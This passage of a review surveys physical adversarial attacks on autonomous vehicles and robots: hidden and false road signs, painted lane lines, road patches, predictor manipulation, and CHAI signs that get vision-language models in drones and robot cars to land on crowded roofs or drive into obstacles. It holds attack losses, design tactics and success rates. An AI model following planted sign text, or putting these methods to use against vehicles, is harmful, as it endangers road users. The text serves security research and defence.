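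The same parts can also make an error worse. A tracker that fills gaps between real detections will also fill gaps between false ones, so an attacker doesn't have to succeed in every frame. Prediction can let a distant error affect how the car drives. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an attacker creates a ghost car out of false lidar points. To trigger hard braking directly, the ghost has to appear very close ahead, and placing one within 5 metres is still difficult. But if the ghost is farther away and moving, the prediction program may predict that it will enter the car's path, and the planner may brake to avoid it.

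### Stop signs in a simulator

Most earlier attack papers tested only the detector. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) studied how the rest of the car would respond. They used a closed-loop test, in which the system's actions change what it senses next, as in real driving.

They picked three published attacks for hiding stop signs: RP₂ (the detector version of the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues), SIB and FTE. They printed full-size signs, filmed them from the road at distances between 45 and 4 metres, and measured how often four detectors found each sign at each distance. Then they drove a simulated car towards a stop sign and randomly deleted detections to match the measured rates. The car had a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system and a speed controller from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance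 system.

The most effective attack hid the sign from its detector 71.2% of the time, and the average over five pairings of attack and detector was about 45%. But the car never crossed the stop line in ten runs of each pairing at each speed (25, 30 and 35 mph).

The explanation lies in where the attacks worked. A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v needs a distance of

d = v²/(2a)

A car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 10 metres to stop from 25 mph, 15 metres from 30 mph and 20 metres from 35 mph. To make the car run the stop sign, an attack has to ensure that the car isn't tracking the sign when it reaches that distance. The attacks mostly worked farther away, when the sign looked small. Under the SIB attack, the detector YOLOv3 still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so a car approaching at 30 mph was tracking the sign before it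 needed to brake.

The attack also added only about five percentage points to the miss rate. The 71.2% is an average over nine distance ranges, and on the same average the detector, YOLOv2, missed the unaltered sign 66.4% of the time. In five of the ranges, it never found the unaltered sign either.

The car's lack of violations depended partly on how hard it braked. In another test, at 35 mph, Wang and colleagues varied the braking rate and the tracker's settings for one of the older attacks, FTE on YOLOv5. The car still never ran the stop sign when it braked firmly, but when it braked more gently, at 3.4 metres per second squared, it ran the sign in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. A car braking at that rate needs about 36 metres to stop from 35 mph, and a stop sign is hard to detect at that distance even without an attack. Wang and colleagues don't report how often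 the car ran an unaltered sign under those conditions, so it is unclear how many of these violations the attack caused.

### Designing the attack around the car

Wang and colleagues then used the same reasoning to improve the attacks. Like most physical attacks, these average over many views of the sign, and earlier versions gave every apparent size in a chosen range the same weight. But a moving camera doesn't record every size equally often. An object of width L at distance D appears s = L·f/D pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels. As the car approaches at a steady speed, the apparent size grows slowly at first and then quickly, so the number of frames at each size is proportional to 1/s². The camera records four times as many frames at a given size as at twice that size.

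The redesigned attack, SysAdv, weights the views in this way and concentrates on distances at which missing the sign can still affect whether the car stops. It ignores distances at which the car could no longer stop in time. The table shows how often the car ran the stop sign, leaving out combinations in which it did not always stop for an unaltered sign.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
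|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ on YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The average rise was around 70 percentage points. The new weights alone added about 20 points and the narrower range alone about 28, so combining them added more than the sum of their separate effects. The changes increased violations much more than missed detections. For FTE on YOLOv5, missed detections rose from 41.0% to 62.3%, while violations at 35 mph went from none of the ten runs to all ten. The original attacks had failed largely because their designers optimised for the wrong distances, and an attacker who knows how the car brakes can correct that.

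Slow cars were harder to fool because they need less distance to stop, and the attacks were weakest at close range. The attack reached the 10% figure at 25 mph only when the search included an extra smoothness term. Without that term, the car stopped every time.

An attack's effect also depends on its target. When the team replaced the stop sign with a pedestrian in a patterned T-shirt, an older attack led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs, and the redesigned one in about 82%. The early failures of attacks on stop signs therefore don't show that the rest of a driving system will usually compensate for a detector's errors.

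These were still white-box attacks on a simulated car, and the simulation may have understated their effect because it deleted detections independently in each frame. Real misses tend to come in runs, which are what make a tracker drop a sign. If each frame has an independent 60% chance of a miss, the chance of six in a row from a given frame is under 5%, but it could be far higher if the misses cluster.

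The redesigned attack did less well in an outdoor trial. *AdROD* (2026), a paper about a defence, describes putting a SysAdv patch on a real stop sign on a private road and filming it from a vehicle approaching from 20 metres away. The patch had no effect on an undefended YOLO detector until frame 126, when the camera was closer. By then a tracker would probably have picked up the sign. The trial used a single set-up and did not try to repeat the 2023 study, but it suggests that the simulated violation rates may not carry over to a real road.

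### Four commercial cars

A year later, much the same team tested three of the attacks on cars that people can buy. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) used four models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, but did not say which result belonged to which car. Two cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits (one did both), which made five functions to attack. The team had no access to the cars' software, so it built each attack on two publicly available detectors and hoped that it would transfer to the cars. Three attacks, two detectors and five functions made 30 combinations.

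Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations had no effect. The other two each worked in all three runs. Both hid a stop sign from the same car, although no attack worked on that car's speed-limit function. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer to other models.

The rates in the original papers were a poor guide to which attack would work:

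| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

FTE had the highest reported success rate, and its original paper included a success on an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four of these cars. RP₂ had the lowest rate in its original paper, but it fooled one of the four every time. Someone who relied on the published rates would have overestimated the danger to most of these cars and underestimated it for one.

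The team ran each combination only three times. An attack with a 40% success rate would fail all three runs in about 22% of such tests, so some of the 28 combinations that failed may work some of the time. None of the original attacks had public code, so the team rebuilt them from the papers. Its versions matched or exceeded the original success rates in two cases and came within three percentage points in the third, so poor copies are unlikely to explain the failures.

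The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, while the team tested one model from each of four brands.

It also measured what appeared on the dashboard, not what the car did. If a stop sign is missing from the display, the sign-recognition system as a whole has failed. That is closer to a driving error than a failure of the detector alone, but a driver may still notice the real sign and brake.

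### Signs that stay in memory

Wang and colleagues think one cause of the low success rate is a design they call spatial memorisation, in which the system remembers a detected sign until the car has passed its location. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present, whereas an ordinary tracker would have dropped it within about three seconds.

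This changes what an attacker has to achieve. Suppose that a system has n separate moments at which it could detect a sign, and that one detection is enough to store it. If the attack works with probability p at each moment, independently of the others, then

hiding a real sign succeeds with probability pⁿ

making a false sign appear succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A hiding attack must work at every moment, while an appearing attack needs to work only once. Over ten moments, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each one succeeds in only 35% of approaches, while an appearing attack that works just 10% of the time at each one succeeds in 65%. When both attacks have the same chance of working at each moment, hiding is never easier than making something appear, and it can be much harder. With five moments and a 50% chance at each, hiding succeeds in 3% of approaches and appearing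 in 97%.

In practice p changes with distance, so Wang and colleagues divide the approach into k equal distance bands and combine the success rate fᵢ in each:

hiding = Πᵢ fᵢ^(m/k)

appearing = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − fᵢ)^(m/k), with m = d/(v·t)

Here d is the distance at which the detector can first find a sign, v is the car's speed, and t is the time the system needs to store a sign. The number of moments, m, is about five for a car that approaches from 30 metres at 25 mph and needs half a second to store a sign. A slower car has more chances to store the sign. The commercial tests took place on a car-park roof at 5 mph. At that speed a 50-metre approach lasts about 22 seconds, compared with 4.5 at 25 mph. If memory works as the formula assumes, the low speed made signs harder to hide than they would be on a road, and some attacks that failed on the roof could do better in traffic.

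When the team applied the formula to the older hiding attacks, in tests where the attacker had full access to the detector, a single weak band was often enough to ruin the result:

| Hiding attack | Average over all distances | Weakest distance band | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

SIB has a hiding version and an appearing version. Frame by frame, the hiding version looked about three times as effective. With memory, the appearing version did better, scoring 87.6% against the hiding version's 45.1%. The usual frame-by-frame scoring therefore exaggerates the danger of hidden signs and understates the danger of false ones, at least for cars with this kind of memory.

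But memory can't fully explain the commercial results. The one car that didn't store signs resisted all six attacks on it, while two attacks succeeded every time against a car that did store them. The cars' detectors may differ from the public ones, which would stop an attack from transferring. Wang and colleagues call memory a possible major factor and say that the reason the two attacks fooled that car is only partly understood.

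### When neighbouring frames agree

The formulas hold only if each moment is an independent trial, which is rarely true. Two frames a twentieth of a second apart show the sign at nearly the same angle and in nearly the same light, so an attack that works in one will probably work in the next.

This positive correlation moves both success rates closer to p. In the extreme case, an attack either works throughout an approach or doesn't work at all. A hiding attack with p = 90% then succeeds in 90% of approaches instead of 35%, and an appearing attack with p = 10% succeeds in 10% instead of 65%. If ten moments behave like three independent ones, the success rates are 73% and 27%.

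The true value usually lies between the two extremes, and an average success rate isn't enough to calculate it. For example, two attacks can each work in half of all frames, the first by succeeding in every second frame and the second by succeeding in every frame of half the approaches. Against a car that remembers signs it detected in earlier frames, the first attack would almost never hide a sign, while the second would hide it in half of the approaches. Researchers therefore need to report the order of hits and misses over each complete approach, as well as the share of frames in which the attack worked.

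The effect of memory on the commercial cars also depends on their design. A system that stored a sign only after more consecutive detections would be harder to fool with a false sign but easier to fool by hiding a real one.

### Newer tests of false signs

If a car's memory helps appearing attacks, they should work better on commercial cars than hiding attacks did, and one later test suggests that they do. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make posters that look like logos or street art but that a detector labels as a road sign of the attacker's choice. They drove two production cars past the posters ten times in each of several set-ups, clearing the cars' memory between runs. The false sign, either a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning about children crossing,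 appeared on the display in 97% of runs. Like the earlier commercial test, this one measured only what the cars displayed and did not check whether they braked.

Most people could tell the posters from real signs. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the poster image contained the real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. This is the attack's main advantage over a counterfeit sign. A counterfeit would probably fool the car just as well, but passers-by would recognise it as a sign.

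In a closed-loop simulation, Ma and colleagues' new posters made a car stop in all ten runs. Three earlier appearing attacks, including SIB, never did. SIB's appearing version had scored highly under the memory formula, which counts any detection before the car passes the sign. In the simulation, however, the car detected SIB's pattern only at short range, too late to affect its driving. The new posters worked from much farther away. An attack that creates a false stop sign, like one that hides a real sign, must work before the braking point to succeed.

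A 2026 experiment on clothing shows how easily a result of this kind can mislead. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red flower and put it on the T-shirts of simulated pedestrians. They looked for a driving system that stopped at stop signs and drove on when there were none, and only one of the 27 they tried did so. (It uses a language model to interpret the scene, so it isn't a standard modular system.)

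One pedestrian with the pattern made the system report more stop signs but never made the car stop. Two pedestrians who stood still, each with half of the pattern, didn't stop it either. When the two walked alongside the car and kept the pattern in view, the car stopped in five of ten runs. This fits the idea that an error has to last to affect the driving.

However, the car also stopped in three of ten runs when the two walkers wore the ordinary flower picture, and in one of ten when they wore plain shirts. With so few runs, the difference between five and three could easily be chance. On the detector that the team used to build the attack, the hidden adversarial pattern worked 32.57% of the time and the ordinary flower 0.66%. But on the driving system, the ordinary flower produced a higher ratio of stop-sign reports to pedestrian reports than the pattern did. So the experiment shows that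 red flowers on moving pedestrians can sometimes stop this simulated car, but not that the pattern added much. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues acknowledge that someone with no technical skill could print the ordinary flower and get the same kind of effect.

Some new papers still test attacks without letting the car react. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts patches on trucks in a driving simulator, but measures only the detector's performance on pictures taken from several viewpoints.

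All the closed-loop tests of signs described here measure only whether the car stops, so the attacker has one bit of control. Ma and colleagues made posters for six different signs, so an attacker may have a somewhat wider choice over what the sign-recognition system reports. An attacker could also try to make the system read one real sign as another, but whether this worked would depend on how the car's memory handles conflicting detections. If the system keeps the first sign it stores, the attack has to work from far away. If a later detection replaces an earlier one, an attacker who wants to change a speed limit needs to succeed only in the last moments before the car passes the sign. Wang and colleagues raise both possibilities but do not test which rule the commercial cars follow.

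## Whether an attacker can choose where a vehicle goes

In the road sign tests, the attacker could choose only whether the vehicle stopped. Choosing where it goes is harder, because the attacker has to influence its steering and speed for several seconds while new sensor data keeps arriving and the vehicle can correct its course. This is therefore a stricter test of whether controlling the model also means controlling the vehicle.

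### What an end-to-end model puts out

An end-to-end driving model is one network that turns sensor input directly into a path or control commands. It has no separate tracker or planner to reduce or correct an error, so an attacker who changes its output should have much more direct control over the steering.

Some of these models output control commands for steering, throttle and brake. Others output waypoints, a short list of points that the vehicle should pass through next. The direction of the waypoints determines the steering, and their spacing determines the speed.

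A model that puts out waypoints needs a controller to convert them into commands. The usual choice is a PID controller (short for proportional, integral, derivative):

u = K_P·e + K_I·∫e dt + K_D·de/dt

Here u is the command, and e is the gap between the direction or speed set by the waypoints and the current one. The constants K weight the three terms. Because the second term adds up past gaps, a lasting error in the waypoints usually affects the steering more than a brief one.

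An attacker can write a loss for either kind of output. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, use this one for steering:

L = λ₁(v − v*)² + λ₂(s − s*)²

Here v and s are the model's speed and steering, v* and s* are the values the attacker chooses, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight each term. If the model outputs waypoints, v comes from the length of the predicted path and s from its direction. To stop the car, the attacker instead pushes the brake value towards its maximum or pulls every waypoint to the car's current position.

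### Painted lines in a simulator

In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019) painted black lines on the road in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A human driver would probably mistake the lines for skid marks. Their main target was a model trained to imitate human drivers. It received a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn right", and its steering and braking commands controlled the car directly.

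They had to run the simulator to see what each pattern did, so they could not follow a gradient. Instead, they used Bayesian optimisation, which statistically estimates how well untried patterns will work and uses those estimates to pick the next one. Each search tried 400 random patterns and then 600 chosen this way.

The result depended heavily on which measure the search maximised. The first was the sum of the steering angles while the lines were in view, which lets the attacker aim for a crash on the left or the right. But the model had learned to steer back after drifting off course, so the angles partly cancelled. The second measure added up the absolute differences from normal steering, so a swerve and its correction both counted. The table shows how many of the 600 chosen patterns caused a driving violation, such as entering the opposite lane.

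| Correct manoeuvre | Search using the sum of angles | Search using absolute differences |
|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 81.8% | 99.8% |
| Straight road | 1.0% | 77.3% |
| Right turn | 27.8% | 100% |

On right turns, collisions rose from 9.5% to 95.2%. However, Boloor and colleagues acknowledge that with the second measure, the attacker can no longer choose which way the car crashes.

They restored the choice in a separate "hijacking" test at a three-way junction. First they commanded the model to take the attacker's turn and recorded its steering angles, θ*. Then they gave it the correct command again and searched for lines that would reproduce the recorded steering:

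minimise Σ |θᵢ − θ*ᵢ|, summed over the frames i of the drive

An attempt counted only if the car took the attacker's turn without a collision or any other violation.

| Correct direction | Attacker's direction | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Straight on | 25.9% |
| Left | Straight on | 23.7% |
| Straight on | Right | 14.8% |
| Left | Right | 14.3% |
| Right | Left | 1.4% |
| Straight on | Left | 0% |

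The attack therefore worked at least sometimes in five of the six configurations. The paper's introduction uses the rarest success, a left turn instead of a right one, as its example. The percentages appear to be shares of the patterns tried, so they measure how hard it is to find a working pattern, not how often the best pattern would work on repeated approaches.

This is evidence that an attacker can choose what a whole vehicle does, although the vehicle was simulated. A car approaching a three-way junction has only two ways to go, so the attacker controls at most one bit. The model could also already make each turn, and the lines only had to trigger it. In a related case, Boloor and colleagues found that lines on a right-hand bend produced internal activity much like that of a left-hand bend, probably because the network responded to them as it would to a kerb. To dictate a whole route,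 an attacker would need working lines at every junction, and ordinary navigation software would probably plan a way back after the first wrong turn.

### Billboards, road patches and a real Tesla

Naman Patel and colleagues used billboards instead in *Overriding Autonomous Driving Systems Using Adaptive Adversarial Billboards* (2022). Wong and colleagues point out that this attack and the painted lines both targeted a model built for an old version of CARLA, and that newer driving programs surround the network with other parts. In *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2021), Takami Sato and colleagues put patterns on the road surface to attack automated lane centring, which keeps a car in the middle of its lane. Lane centring is an attractive target because it steers continuously, so a false lane line can affect the car's path without any change to a sign or a route.

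The best-known test on a real car also used false lane markings. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes how stickers on the road led a Tesla Model S into the oncoming lane while its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, was steering. According to Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course*, the lab had first concluded that the lane recognition was robust, perhaps because Tesla had trained it on broken and partly hidden lines. Its tolerance for such lines reportedly made it easier to fool with a lane that didn't exist.

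According to the South China Morning Post, Tesla replied that this was "not a real-world concern", because a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to do so. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, nevertheless called the research "solid work". Tesla's answer is reasonable for a car with an attentive driver but doesn't apply to a driverless car, and even an attentive driver may have little time to react to a swerve into oncoming traffic.

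IoT Tech Trends' *Tesla Rerouted into Oncoming Traffic with Paint on Road* quotes the lab's suggested technical remedy, which is that a car should ignore a lane if it has information that the lane leads into oncoming traffic. That information would have to come from a source other than the lane markings, such as a map.

Keen Lab also steered the car with a wireless gamepad, even when the driver had not turned on Autopilot. This gave much fuller control of the car's path than the stickers did, but it was conventional hacking, because the researchers had already broken into the Autopilot computer and could send it commands. Tesla said it had fixed this vulnerability in a software update, according to MIT Technology Review.

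### Making a car expect a path that nobody will drive

An attacker can also try to influence a car through its predictions about other road users. Tan, Wang and Kantaros (2022), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Network Trajectory Predictors*, imagine an attacker who drives slightly unusually so that a nearby car predicts a path of the attacker's choice. The nearby car might, for instance, expect the attacker to cut in, and brake. The attack minimises

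J = Σₘ wₘ‖Pₘ − Yₘ‖

where Pₘ is the predicted position at future moment m, Yₘ is the position the attacker wants the predictor to give, and wₘ is the importance of that moment. The attacker's car had to stay within a metre of its normal path, and its speed and acceleration had to stay within the usual range for the recorded traffic.

The team tested two predictors on 100 scenes from each of two collections of recorded traffic. The distances in the table are averages in metres. The last two columns give more weight to later positions, so they are not exactly comparable with the first.

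| Predictor and data | True path to chosen path | Prediction to chosen path, under attack | Prediction to chosen path, with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip++, Apolloscape | 2.36 | 0.14 | 2.26 |
| Grip++, nuScenes | 1.53 | 0.11 | 1.22 |
| Trajectron++, Apolloscape | 2.70 | 0.28 | 2.15 |
| Trajectron++, nuScenes | 0.94 | 0.03 | 1.04 |

Random noise often made the predictions much worse, but it did not bring them close to the path the attacker had chosen. The attack did, so it controlled a fairly rich output, a series of six or twelve future positions. It could not achieve some more ambitious targets unless the attacker's car could drive less normally.

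However, the attacker chose only the path that the predictor forecast for the attacker's own car. Tan and colleagues did not connect the predictor to a planner or a vehicle, so they did not test how another car would respond. They also assumed full access to the predictor. With the faster of two methods, computing one attack took between 13 and 162 seconds on average, so an attacker would have to prepare it in advance or accept a less accurate one. A driver who wants another car to brake can also just cut in front of it, although the adversarial attack doesn't require leaving the lane.

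### Three driving programs in CARLA

Wong and colleagues tested whether attacks on end-to-end models still work when the model is part of a complete driving program, or agent. They ran the original code of three agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, in a closed loop. Other teams had entered these agents in a public CARLA competition. The attacker knew the parameters of each agent's network and could put a conspicuous patch on the road, but knew nothing about the rest of the agent and could not alter its GPS signal.

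Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three agents. The team repeated the test three times for TCP, with the same result. A patch of random noise had no effect, and neither did a patch optimised without allowing for the simulator's lighting and colours. The researchers switched off lighting effects on the patch, which made the attack easier than it would be in sunlight.

The steering attacks targeted TCP and NEAT. The patches were meant to send the car left into the opposite lane on a straight road, and to make it drive straight on at a right-hand bend. At first, every patch failed. The patches moved the waypoints in the direction the attacker wanted, but the steering commands hardly changed.

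Both agents had a rule that compared the direction of the waypoints with the direction of the next GPS point on the route. If the two differed too much, the agent ignored the waypoints and steered towards the GPS point. The PID controller came after this check and could weaken the attack further.

### Replacing the model's output

A failed attack like this has two possible explanations. The patch may have been too weak, in which case a better one might work, or the car may not obey the model even when the attacker controls it completely. To separate them, Wong and colleagues removed the patch from the question. They replaced the direction given by the waypoints with a constant left turn, as if a perfect attack had succeeded, and the car still kept its lane. They then disabled the agents' special rules and repeated the tests:

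| Agent | What the team changed | Rules on | Rules off |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | Patch on the road | Kept its lane | Left its lane |
| TCP | Model's output replaced | Kept its lane | Left its lane |
| NEAT | Patch on the road | Kept its lane | Kept its lane |
| NEAT | Model's output replaced | Kept its lane | Left its lane |

The patch was strong enough to work on TCP, but the rules stopped it. NEAT's rules could overrule even a perfect attack, and without them the patch was still too weak to make the controller turn the wrong way. A stronger patch might have worked on NEAT with the rules off, because replacing the output did.

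This is a powerful test because a patch can affect the car only through the model's output. If a constant left turn in that output doesn't move the car out of its lane, no patch that produces the same output will do so there. Most attack papers can't support such a strong negative conclusion, because a failed attack may only mean that the researchers didn't search hard enough.

But the test covers only the output that the team inserted, and a constant left turn isn't necessarily the most dangerous one. In simplified form, the GPS rule is:

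steer towards m if |m − g| ≤ τ, and towards g otherwise

Here m is the direction of the waypoints, g is the direction of the next GPS point, and τ is the largest difference the agent accepts. A sharp left turn exceeds τ and triggers the rule, but a smaller error might not. A car 1.7 metres wide in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has one metre to spare on each side. If uncorrected, a heading error of 5 degrees would carry it about 1.7 metres sideways over 20 metres. The real effect could be smaller because the agent would keep comparing the two directions as the car drifted. Only a test with many different outputs could show whether it is. An attacker who knew the rule could aim for the most harmful error it allows. Wong and colleagues propose studying attackers with this kind of knowledge.

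The test also can't rule out attacks on the GPS signal or on speed. The GPS rule corrects only direction, which probably explains why the stopping patches worked. Even for direction, the protection varies by location. Wong and colleagues calculate that TCP's rule alone makes steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town, which leaves up to 70% where it might not be enough.

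The experiment was small, covering one town, one straight road and one bend, and its agents dated from 2021 and 2022 and relied on cameras without lidar. The most important gap is that Wong and colleagues report only a stopping attack on Rails. Rails outputs control commands directly and doesn't use GPS points, and it is the closest of the three agents to the model that Boloor and colleagues hijacked. The two papers don't contradict each other, because the painted lines changed the route of a model whose commands went straight to the car, while the patches could not steer two agents that checked the model's output.

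### A newer attack on recorded video

A more recent paper aims at steering and speed together. Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *UniAda*, computed one faint pattern for each of 14 short driving videos, seven simulated and seven real. The pattern had to push the model's steering and acceleration in chosen directions in every frame. For each control, the attack lowers

L = (1/β)·exp(−d·(m(x + δ) − m(x))/β)

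where m(x) is the model's normal output, m(x + δ) is its output with the pattern added, d is +1 or −1 depending on the direction the attacker wants, and β sets how sharply the loss changes. The method also adjusts the balance between the two controls during the search, so that the easier one doesn't dominate.

On two models trained in CARLA, the pattern moved the steering by an average of 29.2° and 25.6° in the chosen direction and raised the speed output by an average of 22.3 and 19.6 km/h. On a third model, tested on real videos, it moved the steering by an average of 3.5° and raised the speed output by an average of 11.0 km/h. Earlier methods sometimes moved the third model's output in the wrong direction. When Zhang and colleagues applied a method designed for billboards to the whole image, this happened in three of the seven videos.

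These figures do not show that an attacker could choose a car's path. UniAda was tested on recorded frames, where the model's outputs did not affect the frames that followed, so the tests could not show whether it would recover as the imitation model did in CARLA. The attacker also changed every pixel of the camera image and had full access to the model. The loss sets the direction of the change but not its size, and every reported test aimed for the same combination of steering right and going faster. The patterns transferred poorly even between the two closely related CARLA models. The models are also older than the paper and come from work published in 2019 and 2022.

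### Whether end-to-end designs remove the checks

If carmakers replace modular systems with end-to-end models, they could remove the parts that protected TCP and NEAT. But a system called end-to-end may still have such parts, since all the agents in the CARLA competition count as end-to-end, including those with GPS rules and PID controllers.

Among the agents with public code, later ones tended to have more parts around the network. Three of the five from 2019 to 2021 output only control commands, and none used lidar. All four from 2022 and 2023 output waypoints and used GPS points, and three of them also used lidar. This trend may not hold for commercial cars, since these are research programs and Wong and colleagues know of no deployed vehicle that uses the ones they attacked. Developers also have a reason to remove GPS rules, because earlier research found that they can cause driving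 errors when nobody is attacking.

Whether an attacker can choose where a vehicle goes therefore depends mostly on whether anything outside the network can overrule its steering, and whether that check uses information the attacker can't change. A carmaker that describes its system only as end-to-end leaves this out. A second network that uses the same camera image might make the same mistake. A map or a GPS route is harder to influence with a patch on the road, but it may not show a closed lane or a stopped lorry. Any rule strict enough to block every wrong turn would also block some necessary ones, so a system that has to drive around obstacles must give the network some freedom to depart from its route, which an attacker could try to use.

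## Vehicles and robots that reason in language

Some newer driving systems describe the road in words before they decide what to do. They are the main example for the fourth step in the argument for escalation, which is that newer designs make attacks easier. A person who can put words in front of the camera may be able to influence the system's decision. If so, an attacker should be able to choose from a wider range of outcomes than painted lines or stickers allow, and with less effort.

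### From pictures to an action

DriveLM is a research system that uses a vision-language model to drive. As Burbano and colleagues describe it, the model receives six camera pictures, three facing forwards and three backwards, with questions about what is ahead, what other road users will probably do and what the car should do next. The answers lead to a high-level action such as braking or turning left. Because the model processes the pictures and questions together, it can interpret words on a roadside sign much as it interprets the questions.

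A vision-language-action (VLA) model outputs movements or a path directly, sometimes with a written explanation. An attacker who changes the explanation doesn't necessarily change the path.

### Signs that drones and robot cars followed

CHAI, the attack by Burbano and colleagues, assumes that the attacker can place a sign in the vehicle's view but has no access to the model's parameters and never touches the vehicle. It also assumes that the attacker knows the standing instructions the vehicle's software sends to the model and can test pictures on the same model beforehand. Testing pictures is easy if a drone uses a commercial model that anyone can query, and harder if a carmaker has trained its own.

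The attack searches for a sign that makes the model give the attacker's answer on as many pictures of the scene as possible. There are too many possible signs to try them all, so the search has two stages. In the first, another language model generates short phrases and uses the results of testing them to generate more, until there is a list of ten. The second stage looks for the best combination of phrase, letter colour and background colour. It tries random combinations, keeps the best, samples more often from similar ones and repeats.

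The team tested GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, and InternVL2.5, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The figures below show the share of pictures for which the model gave the attacker's answer. The first three tasks use digital signs in pictures not used in the search, and the last two use printed signs photographed by a small robot car.

| Task and the attacker's aim | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
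|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing: choose the crowded roof | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone search: take an ordinary car for a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| DriveLM: choose a wrong manoeuvre | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car: drive on, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car: drive on, sign to one side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

GPT-4o's result for DriveLM was almost the same, at 81.8%, on the pictures used in the search. Signs optimised for a single picture were less reusable. In the landing task, they worked 84.4% of the time on the pictures they were optimised for but only 48.4% on new ones.

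Burbano and colleagues also ran the landing task in a closed loop in a drone simulator. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but it landed on the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs when a sign marked that roof as safe. This is good evidence that the sign's effect can last through a whole manoeuvre, although the test repeated one flight path over one pair of roofs.

In the robot-car test, another vehicle blocked the way, so the model should have told the car to stop. In one answer, GPT-4o identified the obstacle and noted that the car could collide if it moved forward. It then treated the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe and told the car to proceed. Better object detection would not have prevented this error, because the model had already detected the obstacle.

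### Cheaper, but with few outcomes to choose from

CHAI needs much less than the attacks that altered images to dictate a model's reply, since it worked on a closed model with signs printed on paper. When Burbano and colleagues gave the search access to InternVL's parameters, the results were essentially the same, so keeping the parameters secret does little to protect against this attack.

The attacker gains much less choice over what the system does. The drone chooses between two roofs and the robot car can go or stop, so the attacker controls one bit in each case. DriveLM offers a few more manoeuvres, and the team targeted several of them. None of these tests had the attacker dictate a route or a long series of actions.

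"Success" also mostly means that the model named the action the attacker wanted. The DriveLM pictures came from recorded drives, so the model's answers didn't control a car. For the robot car, the success rates also come from photographs, taken with different lighting and positions. Whether a collision happened would depend on how the rest of the vehicle handled the command. A distance sensor that stopped the car in front of any obstacle would have blocked the attack regardless of the sign.

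How much a sign increases the rate of the attacker's answer varies a lot. DriveLM with InternVL gave that answer for a third of the pictures without a sign, and the sign added only 18 percentage points, with wide margins of error on both figures. In the robot-car test, the team measured the rate without an attack after removing the objects that carried the signs. A sign with irrelevant text would have been a better control, because it would have separated the effect of the words from the effect of an extra object.

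Both models date from 2024, and neither had special training for driving. Newer models might be better at rejecting an absurd instruction, or they might be more vulnerable because they read better. Burbano and colleagues found that their signs carried over to new pictures more successfully with GPT-4o than with InternVL, and they suggest this is because GPT-4o reads better.

Some newer evidence suggests that a sign has much less influence when it competes with an instruction. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, tested seven models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They criticise CHAI for asking the model an open question, such as what the vehicle should do, without giving it any other instruction. In their own tests, the user gave the agent a task, and text in the picture pointed to a different plan. They report that models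 could read the text well but often used it little in their decisions, with rates below 10%.

That is far from CHAI's 80% or 90%, but the two studies differ in more than the user's instruction. Chang and colleagues' basic attack used plain signs, without CHAI's search for the best wording and colours, and its main tasks were editing images and handling household objects. Their measure of success was also more lenient, counting a plan as hijacked if it was closer to the attacker's plan than to the user's, even if it didn't match. They also found that models with stronger spatial perception were more likely to follow a harmful sign than a helpful one, so newer models aren't necessarily safer.

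### Whether an obeyed sign is an adversarial example

A sign that makes a robot car drive into an obstacle fits the definition of an adversarial example, even though the model reads the sign correctly. The attack works because the model follows an instruction from an untrusted source, unlike a sticker that makes a model misread a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

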